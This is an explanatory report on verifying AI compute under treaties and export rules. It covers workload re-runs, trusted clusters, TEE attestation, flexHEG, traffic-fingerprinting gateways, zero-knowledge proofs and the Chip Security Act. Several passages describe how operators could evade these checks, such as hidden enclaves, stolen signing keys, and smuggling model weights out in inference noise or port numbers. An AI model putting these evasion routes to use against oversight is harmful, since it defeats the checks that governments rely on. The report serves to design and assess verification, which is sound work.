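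Compute accounting also reduces privacy, because the accounts have to cover every large job at the site, whereas a re-run concerns only the job that the verifier has chosen. If a university uses 2,000 of the chips to simulate the climate, the verifier can't distinguish them from 2,000 chips training a secret model until the university declares its work. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors, devising separate checks for it, or examining it openly if it isn't sensitive. In each case, people with no connection to advanced AI would have to change how they work or let someone examine their work.

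### What the operator has to hand over

A re-run needs nearly everything that went into the original run, including the random seed. The seed is the starting number a computer uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the order of the training data.

| What the re-run needs | Why | What it is worth to a rival or a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | The other chips must follow the same procedure | Reveals methods that took years to develop and that would improve other models too |
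| Training data | The model must see the same examples | May contain personal details and licensed or secret material; the selection is itself a trade secret |
| Intermediate weights | They are the start and the expected result of each segment | A late checkpoint is almost as good as the finished model |
| Random seeds | They reproduce the original random choices | Little alone, but with the rest they let a thief repeat the run closely |
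| Users' requests and the answers | Needed to check inference | May reveal illnesses, legal problems or business plans |

Choosing segments at random saves the verifier a lot of work but protects the operator much less. A 3 per cent sample exposes only about 3 per cent of the training data, but a single segment reveals most of the code, because the code is the same throughout most of the run. Sampling also does little to protect the weights, because the verifier will almost certainly receive a nearly finished model. The chance that none of 295 random segments comes from the last twentieth of the run is less than one in a million.

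The operator could ask to exclude the final days of training from the re-run. That would partly protect the finished model, but the operator would know it could cheat on those days without being checked.

### The trusted cluster

In the simplest arrangement, the operator sends the files to the verifier, which repeats the work on its own machines. The verifier could then rely on the result, but it would also have a copy of everything in the table. If the operator repeated the work in its own data centre instead, it would keep its secrets, but it could rig the machines to report a match.

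A trusted cluster is meant to solve both problems by dividing control. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and runs the chips, so it has reason to believe the results. The operator controls the room around them, so that a lot of information can enter but only a short verdict can leave. The operator can cut off the network, block radio signals with a metal enclosure, search people for storage devices as they leave, and watch what appears on the screens.

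If the verdict is one bit for each segment, a check of 295 segments releases 295 bits. Even if the verifier ran this check every day and used every bit to copy out a 200-gigabyte model, it would take about 15 million years. Guards can take bribes, but the operator already runs that risk in its own data centres.

Even a one-bit message can do harm, because it can answer any yes-or-no question, including one the agreement may not allow the verifier to ask, such as whether the model learned from a particular company's files. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator check the content of each message as well as its length, and that the agreed software limit what a test can do with the model. Reading every test beforehand would protect the operator best, but it would also let the operator prepare for the tests, so the verifier will want to keep some of them secret.

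The chips are a bigger problem. An American verifier checking a training run from a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips would prefer to repeat the run on the same model of chip, because different chips give slightly different results. But it would then have to trust a Chinese company to have built the chips honestly. A hidden circuit might detect the test and output whatever weights the operator had declared. If the verifier filled the cluster with American chips instead, the Chinese operator might fear a hidden circuit that stored or transmitted its secrets.

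Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around this. The operator could convert its program to run on chips that the verifier trusts, although the results would match less closely. The verifier could also imitate the suspect chip in software on a trusted one, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, imitating one of the 10,000 segments in the example would take about as much computing as the entire original run.

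Inspectors could also take some of the chips apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the declared design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so they could examine only a sample. Even if the pictures matched perfectly, the design itself could still contain a back door, so someone would also have to understand the design.

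The software needs similar care, because the cluster has to run a program written by the party under suspicion. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues prefer to rely on a small hypervisor, a program that keeps programs on the same machine separate, because some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told them that such a hypervisor would be good enough even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

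These problems are easier to manage in a cluster of a few hundred chips than across all of a country's data centres. In a small cluster, the verifier can surround suspect AI chips with processors and network equipment from suppliers it trusts, compare results across several makes of chip, and perhaps replace a faulty design. Doing the same for millions of chips already in use would cost far more.

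Still, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the work governments would have to start early. If governments signed an agreement before such a cluster existed, they would have to choose between re-running workloads in the open and not re-running them at all. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside the operator's own chips, might remove the need for a separate building, but only if both sides trusted those chips.

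### Why honest runs disagree

Large AI jobs often give different answers when they are run again. Chips round off numbers to save space, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, one common 16-bit format can't represent 2,049. A chip that adds 1 to 2,048 rounds the result back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first and then adds 2,048, it gets 2,050.

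An AI chip adds up huge quantities of numbers, many at the same time, and small differences in timing can change the order of addition, which can slightly change the result. A different model of chip, or a cluster of 500 chips repeating a job first done on 10,000, may also divide the work differently. In training, each step builds on the last, so small differences can grow, which is another reason to keep segments short. In a chatbot's answer, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and everything after that word may then be different.

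The verifier can control these differences by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order, which can slow them down, or by using whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Alternatively, it can measure how much honest runs vary and set the tolerance accordingly. A verifier who checks inference can also make the second run follow the recorded words and compare the model's internal numbers at each step, so that one changed word doesn't disrupt the whole comparison.

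The tolerance is hard to set. If honest segments failed the comparison once in 1,000 times, a check of 295 segments would raise at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time, and a check of 2,590 would raise two or three on average. Each false alarm might lead to demands for more records. A looser tolerance would avoid these alarms, but a cheater could then pass off a forged checkpoint as a rounding difference.

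The evidence so far is moderately good. Baker and colleagues conclude that operators could control the chips' randomness during inference at low cost. For training, they cite experiments by Choi and colleagues in which honest runs varied randomly by only a small amount compared with the signs of cheating. However, that comparison covers only variation from the hardware's random behaviour, and a treaty would often require the verifier to use a different model of chip. A few experiments are also a weak basis for setting a false alarm rate for runs on thousands of chips.

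### Opening the code and data to reviewers

A successful re-run proves that a training run took place as declared, but not that the rules allowed it. An operator might honestly declare a model that it trained on prohibited biological data, and every segment would match. To catch such a violation, a person or program has to inspect the contents of the code and data.

The MIRI draft goes further than sampled re-runs and would open training code and data to supervised review. This is because monitored runs may use only approved techniques, and a reviewer can't tell from the weights or a power reading which technique a developer used. Reading the code is also the most direct way to find the padding and the false "training" programs described above.

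But reviewers remember what they read. If an engineer from a rival country spends a week with a company's training code, she will leave with ideas from it, and neither a search at the door nor the trusted cluster's limit on outgoing bits can prevent that. For code, supervised review may therefore be more dangerous than a re-run that no person watches.

Host officials could limit leaks by accompanying reviewers continuously, as they have done with nuclear inspectors for decades, to make sure that the reviewers copy nothing and keep to agreed questions. The draft's exemption for small training runs also helps, because a university that trains a small model would not have to open its code. Even so, Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries a risk of leaks.

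People could not review all the training data anyway. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Training a 100-billion-weight model with 10^24 FLOP would therefore use about 1.7 trillion tokens, or well over a trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 9,000 years to read them.

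Most of the review would have to be automated. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the statistics of the data look normal, tracing samples back to public sources, and having an AI model search for anything suspicious. These checks could run inside the trusted cluster, so that no foreign reviewer reads the data. The model could make mistakes, though, and an operator might disguise prohibited data to fool it. The verifier would also have to keep the operator from getting a copy of the model, because the operator could test disguises on it until one worked.

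### Keeping records for later checks

A verifier can repeat a job only if the records still exist, so operators would have to keep material they might otherwise delete. Storage is not the main obstacle. Ten thousand checkpoints of 200 gigabytes each come to 2 petabytes, or about $40,000 of hard drives at $20 a terabyte. Saving some extra numbers used in training might multiply that by six, but the total would still be tiny beside the cost of the chips. Baker and colleagues also expect storage to add little cost or delay.

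They are more concerned about confidentiality, especially for users' requests. If a chatbot handles 100 million requests a day, the verifier needs to repeat only about 3,000 a day to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1 per cent of them. Those 3,000 would go into a sealed cluster, and perhaps no human would ever read them. But an operator that had to keep every request for a year would accumulate 36.5 billion. At four kilobytes each, they would take up about 146 terabytes, which a thief could fit on a few dozen hard drives.

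In this example, the archive is a greater danger to users than the check. Encrypting it would help, as would leaving it with the operator and giving the verifier only hashes. But hashes complicate deletion. If a user asks the company to erase a conversation and the verifier later selects it, the company will be unable to produce it, just as if it were hiding something. An agreement would need a way to record legitimate deletions without giving cheaters an easy excuse.

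It might be better for the verifier to choose its sample at the end of each day. The operator would keep the 3,000 selected requests and could delete the rest that night. The sample would still be random and chosen after the declaration, so the operator couldn't prepare for it.

The drawback is that the verifier could not re-run old workloads. Baker and colleagues point out that stored code and data could deter cheating, because an operator who cheats undetected today might be caught by better tests later. A whistleblower might also report in June something that happened in March, after the relevant records had been deleted. Governments might reasonably agree on different retention periods for different records, such as years for hashes and training code but only a day for users' conversations.

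## Checks designed to keep the contents hidden

Re-running a workload gives strong evidence, but the operator must first give its code, data and weights to another machine. Engineers have proposed several ways to get similar evidence while keeping the contents hidden. The AI chip could report which program it is running, a separate processor beside the chip could inspect the work, or a gateway could take fingerprints of all data entering and leaving the building. Each would reveal much less to the verifier than an open re-run. But these methods require trusting the equipment, and in a treaty between rivals, the other side may have built it or may have unsupervised access to it for years.

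### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that keeps data private, even from the machine's owner, and can prove which code is running there. Cloud companies already sell this protection. A hospital could use it to process patient records on rented computers without letting the cloud company's staff read them.

On an ordinary cloud machine, the software that manages the hardware can read every program's memory. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that in a protected area, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips and keeps the key where no software can reach it. Someone who copied the memory would get only scrambled data, but they could still see which parts of the memory the program used and when.

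Attestation is proof of which code is running. As the machine starts, the processor takes a hash of each piece of software it loads and adds it to a running record. It then signs the record with a secret key the manufacturer fused into the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the record with the hash of the program both sides approved. The verifier also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed record, so the operator can't reuse an old one.

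Suppose our operator with 10,000 H100s says it only runs inference on an approved model. An inspector could review its inference program once, including the safety filters and a counter that logs how much work the chips do. After that, every machine would attest that it had started exactly that program, so nobody would have to read users' conversations. Gloria Z points out that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use similar designs for private AI services. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to find and fix many of the faults that would also matter for a treaty.

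However, the attestation covers one program, and the chip may also be running another. The operator's management software could start a second protected area running a different program, and neither area can detect the other. Gloria Z calculates that 1 per cent of 10,000 chips, hidden in this way, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days at full speed. At half speed it would take closer to eight months, but would still break the MIRI draft's limit. The verifier would therefore also need compute accounting.

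The record also covers only what its designers thought to include. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and heavily emphasised settings that could change the program's behaviour but were missing from the record. If a setting like this could turn off a safety filter, the operator could use it without changing the hash. Because the chip makes the record at start-up, an intruder who altered the program later might leave no trace in the record.

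Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who can issue or steal the signing keys can forge a valid report for any program, even without the chip. If Beijing obtained Huawei's keys, an American verifier could receive valid reports from every Huawei chip in China and learn nothing from them. China would have the same worry about Nvidia. Gloria Z considers this the biggest unanswered question about the technology.

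Finally, researchers have published attacks that broke these protections. Manufacturers designed the protections mainly to stop hostile software and prying administrators, but a state that owns the chips can attack them in a laboratory. A successful attack might let the operator forge reports or let an intruder read users' data. Gloria Z considers the present systems too vulnerable for a treaty, but thinks engineers could fix many of the faults. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the systems may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. Between rival states, attestation would be useful supporting evidence, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

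### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Petrie and Aarne want to avoid having to trust the AI chip. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would put a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip and lock both inside a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor would be much simpler than the AI chip, and its makers could publish the whole design for both sides to inspect without revealing Nvidia's or Huawei's trade secrets.

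In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor. The processor encrypts outgoing data and shares the key only with other approved chips, so it can identify which chips are working together. This matters because a single chip in a huge training run looks much like a chip doing any other heavy arithmetic.

To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the guarantee processors could attach a signed count of operations to the data they exchange, so that the model's running total is passed from chip to chip. When the run ends, they would issue a certificate that the total stayed below the limit. The verifier would receive the certificate but not the model. Other rules could cover the training data, which the processor would identify by its hash, or the conditions under which a company may run a finished model.

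The AI chip might report its work falsely, so the guarantee processor should be able to repeat some of it. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it could re-check about half a per cent of the calculations as they happen. The processor might also read the AI chip's memory and power draw to see whether they fit the declared job.

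How much privacy this gives depends on whether people or software apply the rule. The simplest version keeps detailed logs for human auditors, who would see much of what the design was supposed to hide. An automatic check would be more private, but someone has to write a program that can recognize a forbidden workload in code it has never seen. Developers could make this easier by describing their calculations in a standard form or using approved software, but they would lose some freedom to experiment.

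The enclosure has to stop people from removing or bypassing the guarantee processor. If the verifier only wants to know about past work, the enclosure only needs to show that somebody opened it. That isn't enough to enforce a promise about future work, because the operator could break the seal and carry on using the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an enclosure that permanently disables the AI chip when it detects tampering. It might do this with a surge of voltage, fuses built into the chip, or a tiny charge of a material that burns through the chip.

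The enclosure would be difficult to build. Some AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so it must let air or coolant through without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, although they can't say what doing so would cost per chip.

#### The danger of an off switch

Because the guarantee processors can enforce rules, an intruder who took them over could shut down a country's AI chips in the middle of a war. Taking over a meter or a camera would not give an intruder that power, though a meter might reveal secrets. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, one false command to the example site could destroy more than $300 million of equipment.

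*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a milder form of enforcement, in which a chip without a current licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. A mistake would not destroy the chip, but whoever issued the licences could still bring a data centre almost to a halt. Ansari considers the main objection political, because many states would refuse to give a foreign power that much leverage over them.

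Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve any change to the rules. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing their decisions. If all three must agree before the chip may run, one corrupt processor can stop it. Under a majority vote, stopping the chip takes two, but two corrupt processors can also let forbidden work through, which would otherwise take all three.

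A version that only reports violations seems much more realistic for rival states. It could not stop a government that openly abandoned the agreement, but neither side would have to install an off switch controlled by its rival in its own data centres.

#### Time and cost

Petrie and Aarne hoped to see flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. However, their own estimates imply that if manufacturers built it into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work until older chips no longer mattered for advanced AI. Replacing each server's network card with one that contained a guarantee processor would be faster, and outside companies might be able to do it without much help from the chip's maker. But the card would have access only to traffic leaving the server unless it could also read the chip's memory.

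They don't give a price for the finished device, but suggest that developers might tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent normally, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if political leaders strongly backed the plan. Encryption would also use some of the chip's computing capacity. For an H100, they estimate about 0.5 per cent for traffic to the wider network, 3 per cent for the fast links to neighbouring chips, and 11 per cent for everything that passes between the chip and its memory.

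### Fingerprinting the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026), released by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes monitoring the cables between the data centre and the outside world. The design leaves the AI chips as they are, because a secret training run is of limited use if nobody can get the model out of the building. A gateway would hash all traffic in both directions, and the operator would later have to explain any part of it that the verifier chose.

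SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code that starts with 2cf24dba. The code for "Hello", with a capital letter, starts with 185f8db3. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the word, but anyone who has the word can calculate the code again. A verifier who stored the first code in March could therefore check in June whether the message was "hello", and the operator couldn't pretend it was "Hello".

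Networks carry data in small packets, and the gateway would hash them in groups. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each packet contains one token of a chatbot's answer and each hash covers 150 packets. If the chatbot gives one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40.

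The operator keeps the text and a list of which answers went into which hash. If the verifier later picks the first hash, the operator sends both prompts and both answers to a trusted cluster. The cluster runs the declared model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the new hash matches the old one, the traffic came from the declared work. After enough random checks, the verifier can be fairly confident that most of the traffic came from declared work.

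#### Guessing what is behind a hash

Hashes protect long messages much better than short ones. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker whose chip tries 200 trillion hashes a second. In a month, the attacker could find almost any sensible phrase of fewer than seven tokens. They therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens behind each hash, or hashing many packets together.

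Longer groups don't help if the verifier already has the text. Someone with a stolen document could hash it and check whether the same code appears in the records. Adding something unpredictable to each packet, such as an exact time or a random number, would prevent this. But the operator could then hide messages in those values, so Cankaya and colleagues want rules limiting how many of them may leave the building.

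#### Doing without a processor that both sides trust

Each side has reason to distrust a gateway that the other built. A gateway from the verifier might send out copies of users' conversations, and one from the operator might send false hashes. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

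The Oxford design divides the work instead. The verifier's processor calculates the hashes and sends them out through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in two, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the verifier's processor sent anything extra.

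The verifier's processor could still leak secrets by slightly changing the timing of its signals, so the operator's device receives the hashes and sends them on at regular intervals. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed the hashes. Each side then has to trust only its own processors and some pieces of glass that both can inspect under a microscope.

The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the technical labels on each packet. For example, each connection has a "port number" that the sender can often choose freely. A sender can transmit one bit per connection by choosing between 5000 and 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, this comes to about 10 megabytes a day.

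A device in the gateway would replace these numbers with random ones. So that neither side controls the random numbers, each side commits to a secret number and reveals it only after the other has committed. Both sides then combine the two secret numbers. If these are single bits, the result could be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. As long as one side chooses at random, the other can't control the result.

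#### What the gateway would miss

The largest known gap is in the chatbot's answers, where an operator can hide a message in the small differences that the check has to allow between the original output and a re-run. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past the check. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send out 40 megabits of hidden data a second, or a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same 0.1 bits per token, the example site could send out a 200-gigabyte model in about nine days.

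Until developers make inference exactly repeatable, the gateway would slow the removal of a secret model but not prevent it. Developers have made progress on this, and Cankaya and colleagues point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which makes inference repeatable and reportedly slows it only slightly.

The gateway also can't detect work whose result never leaves or is very short. An operator could use hidden computation to choose between two military plans and send out the choice as a single bit. Instructions could reach the chips inside ordinary-looking user requests, which the design does not restrict. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody bypassed the gateway using a radio transmitter or the power cable.

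Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation of part of the design handled 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built individual parts that work at that speed, but the complete device still needs testing.

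Storage would be affordable. In a deliberately pessimistic estimate for 100,000 chips, the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Theft would be a greater worry, as it is with any archive of users' conversations that is kept for a long time.

### Cankaya's wider system

The Oxford design covers the gateway but not the later comparison. Cankaya's system overview, a working draft from MIRI, tries to cover the rest. The most important difference is that the comparison would happen in a sealed room inside the operator's own data centre, so confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

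The room would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would receive the same records and repeat the same work. A verdict could leave the room only if their results matched, and the operator and the verifier would both see a copy of it.

The clusters need fast AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect, so Cankaya would pair each chip with a much simpler device that its owner trusts. The simple device gives the AI chip the inputs but not the result the operator declared, then compares the chip's result with the declared one. A hidden circuit in the AI chip couldn't fake a match, because it wouldn't have the declared result.

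Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Several basic questions are still open, including how to install the clusters safely and how to power them. A room in every data centre would create more places where information could leak. A shared room would be easier to guard, but confidential data would have to travel to it.

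Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can often serve a model by themselves, so a gateway around them handles little more than text. A large training run needs either a gateway around the entire cluster or devices that sample the heavy data traffic between its chips. Engineers are still testing whether splitters work reliably on links that fast.

#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

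Cankaya's alternative plan would remove the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could prove that the declared model produced a given answer without showing the verifier the model's weights. The main problem is the amount of computation this takes. One system took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. The pass itself normally takes a tiny fraction of that time.

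Random sampling makes this less of an obstacle. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests were false. Larger models would need more chips.

But these proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round off fractions, so the proven answer may differ slightly from the one the user received. Most such systems also reveal the model's architecture. And a proof that the approved model answered a question doesn't show whether the user asked for help with something forbidden. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually be the most private option, but engineers could probably build the sealed room sooner.

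### Which parts exist

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four groups, from those that governments could use now to those that are only ideas. The first group includes physical inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records. On-chip counters of operations, flexHEG and trusted execution environments strong enough for a treaty all need more research. The taxonomy does not include gateways that fingerprint traffic.

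| Design | What the verifier receives | What people have to trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | A signed record of the software that started | The manufacturer, its keys and the chip's defences | On sale for commercial privacy; Ansari says treaty use needs research |
| FlexHEG | A certificate that the work met a rule | The guarantee processor and the enclosure | An early prototype that measures power; Ansari says it needs research |
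| Oxford gateway | Hashes of traffic | Each side's own processors, the splitters and the guards | Commercial parts, but no complete device |
| Cankaya's system | Hashes and short verdicts | Each side's own devices and the sealed room | A working draft |

Ordinary AI chips already have some of the features these checks need. According to Ansari, the H100 has a fused secret key, can check the signature on its system software, and counts its own operations. But Nvidia built these features for cloud customers and finding faults, not for use against a government that owns the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

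Ansari also argues that the equipment doesn't have to be impossible to break. A state could defeat one chip in a laboratory, but doing the same to thousands would be very expensive and would probably leave evidence for inspectors to find. That standard is sensible for detecting large violations but works less well for protecting secrets, because a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. It also doesn't cover a back door added at the factory, which could be in every chip from the start.

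### What leaks when everything works

Encryption and hashes hide what a message contains, but they don't automatically hide when it was sent or how long it was. Even with a trusted execution environment, someone watching the network may match a burst of activity on a machine to a particular user's request. They wouldn't learn what the user asked, but they might learn that a law firm used the service heavily the night before a merger.

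The Oxford gateway would produce more hashes when traffic was heavier. At full load, with one token per packet and 150 packets per hash, the example site would produce about 133,000 hashes a second. If that fell to 13,000 at night, the verifier could work out when the customers were asleep. A sudden rise after months of light traffic might show that the operator had launched a new product or copied a finished model off the site. The operator could hide these patterns with dummy traffic, but the verifier would have to check that the dummy packets contained no messages.

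Cankaya would let the operator attach labels to the hashes, such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download", so that the verifier could choose its checks better. The labels would improve detection, but they would also reveal to a rival what the data centre was doing minute by minute. In one version of flexHEG, the guarantee processors request permission from an outside authority before a group of chips starts to communicate. The authority would learn the size and timing of every large job. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version in which each processor checks its own list of approved chips, which would avoid this disclosure.

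### When a check raises an alarm

Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can fail. If the operator can't produce a record that matches the stored hash, the operator has failed the check outright. If the record matches but the re-run gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the work, or there may be a technical fault. If the three clusters in the sealed room disagree, no verdict leaves the room and both sides have to find out why.

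A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a damaged disk. Suppose the verifier checks 3,000 records a day and one honest record in 100,000 fails. The example site would then have a false alarm about once a month, and if every alarm led to a full inspection, foreign inspectors would visit an honest operator about a dozen times a year.

If a check fails, the first response could be to repeat it on other machines, which reveals nothing new. If it fails again, someone may have to read the record, which may belong to several people. In the example with 150 packets, the first hash covered two users' answers. At a busy site, where many users' packets mix on the same cable, it might cover pieces of 150 conversations. Hashing more packets together makes their contents harder to guess, but exposes more people when an investigator has to read them.

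Either side might also cause alarms on purpose. Each time a verifier's device deliberately reported a fault, it would send out one bit of information, and it might give inspectors an excuse to open a record they were curious about. An operator could cause harmless faults until everyone got used to them, then blame a real violation on the same problem. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many faults are acceptable, and on steps that each reveal a little more until the two sides can settle the cause. The draft does not say what those steps should be.

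A reasonable sequence would be to let a program search the record inside the sealed room, then let one investigator from a neutral country read it with the operator's staff present, and only then consider a wider inspection. A user whose conversation was in the record would still lose some privacy because of a fault that had nothing to do with them.

A flexHEG enclosure that detects tampering should erase the chip's data and keys before a thief can reach them. But after a false alarm, the operator would also lose the records that could have shown what the chip was doing.

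## Chips that report their location

Most equipment for checking workloads in private still needs years of development, but the United States may soon require a much simpler check on whether exported AI chips have gone to China illegally. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by sending chips through other countries. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

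Knowing where chips are would help to enforce rules on AI, because inspectors can count and monitor chips only at sites they know about. A chip's location reveals nothing about what the chip is computing.

### The first bill and Nvidia's denial

U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill a week later. Cotton's version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible signs that someone had moved a chip, passed it to another user or tampered with it.

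The bill would also have had Commerce spend up to a year studying mechanisms beyond location reporting, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and then require any it judged appropriate. The bill did not mention kill switches, which let somebody disable a device remotely, but a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reasonably concluded that the bill left open the possibility of requiring them.

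In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) softened the bill by accepting on-site audits and company certifications as alternatives to electronic checks. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, called on the government to explore location features on AI chips.

China objected before any of this became law. At the end of July, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The regulator also claimed that American AI experts had revealed a remote shutdown function in Nvidia's chips, according to a news story that Aggregoctt reposted as *Nvidia warns of disaster*.

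Nvidia replied in August with a post in English and Chinese titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post denies that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors (hidden ways into a device), kill switches or spyware, and urges policymakers not to require them. It addressed both Chinese customers who feared that such controls existed and American lawmakers who might want to add them.

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced the software it now calls Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the software can show where each chip is but can't disable it. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because customers could choose not to install it.

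### From the committee vote to Nvidia's order

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill as untested and possibly unworkable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

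The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. That is very little for a programme covering chips worth billions of dollars, but it excludes companies' compliance costs.

Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The Senate's version included it by October, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

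The bill gained support in November because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and is under US criminal investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the House bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

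On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the final defence package, according to people familiar with the matter whom Eastland cites in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the three chip bills had changed little.

As of 4 December, the Act was not yet law. Negotiators had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

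Nvidia had started to act on its own by then. In November, it reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia says that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

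It is too early to say how much this order will achieve. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out that nobody outside Nvidia knows when the order takes effect, which generations of chips it covers or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses.

### How a delay limits the distance

The easiest way to locate a computer is to look up its internet address, but its owner can route the traffic through another country. A better method is to time a signal, since no signal travels faster than light. In the version Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

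Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × delay ÷ 2

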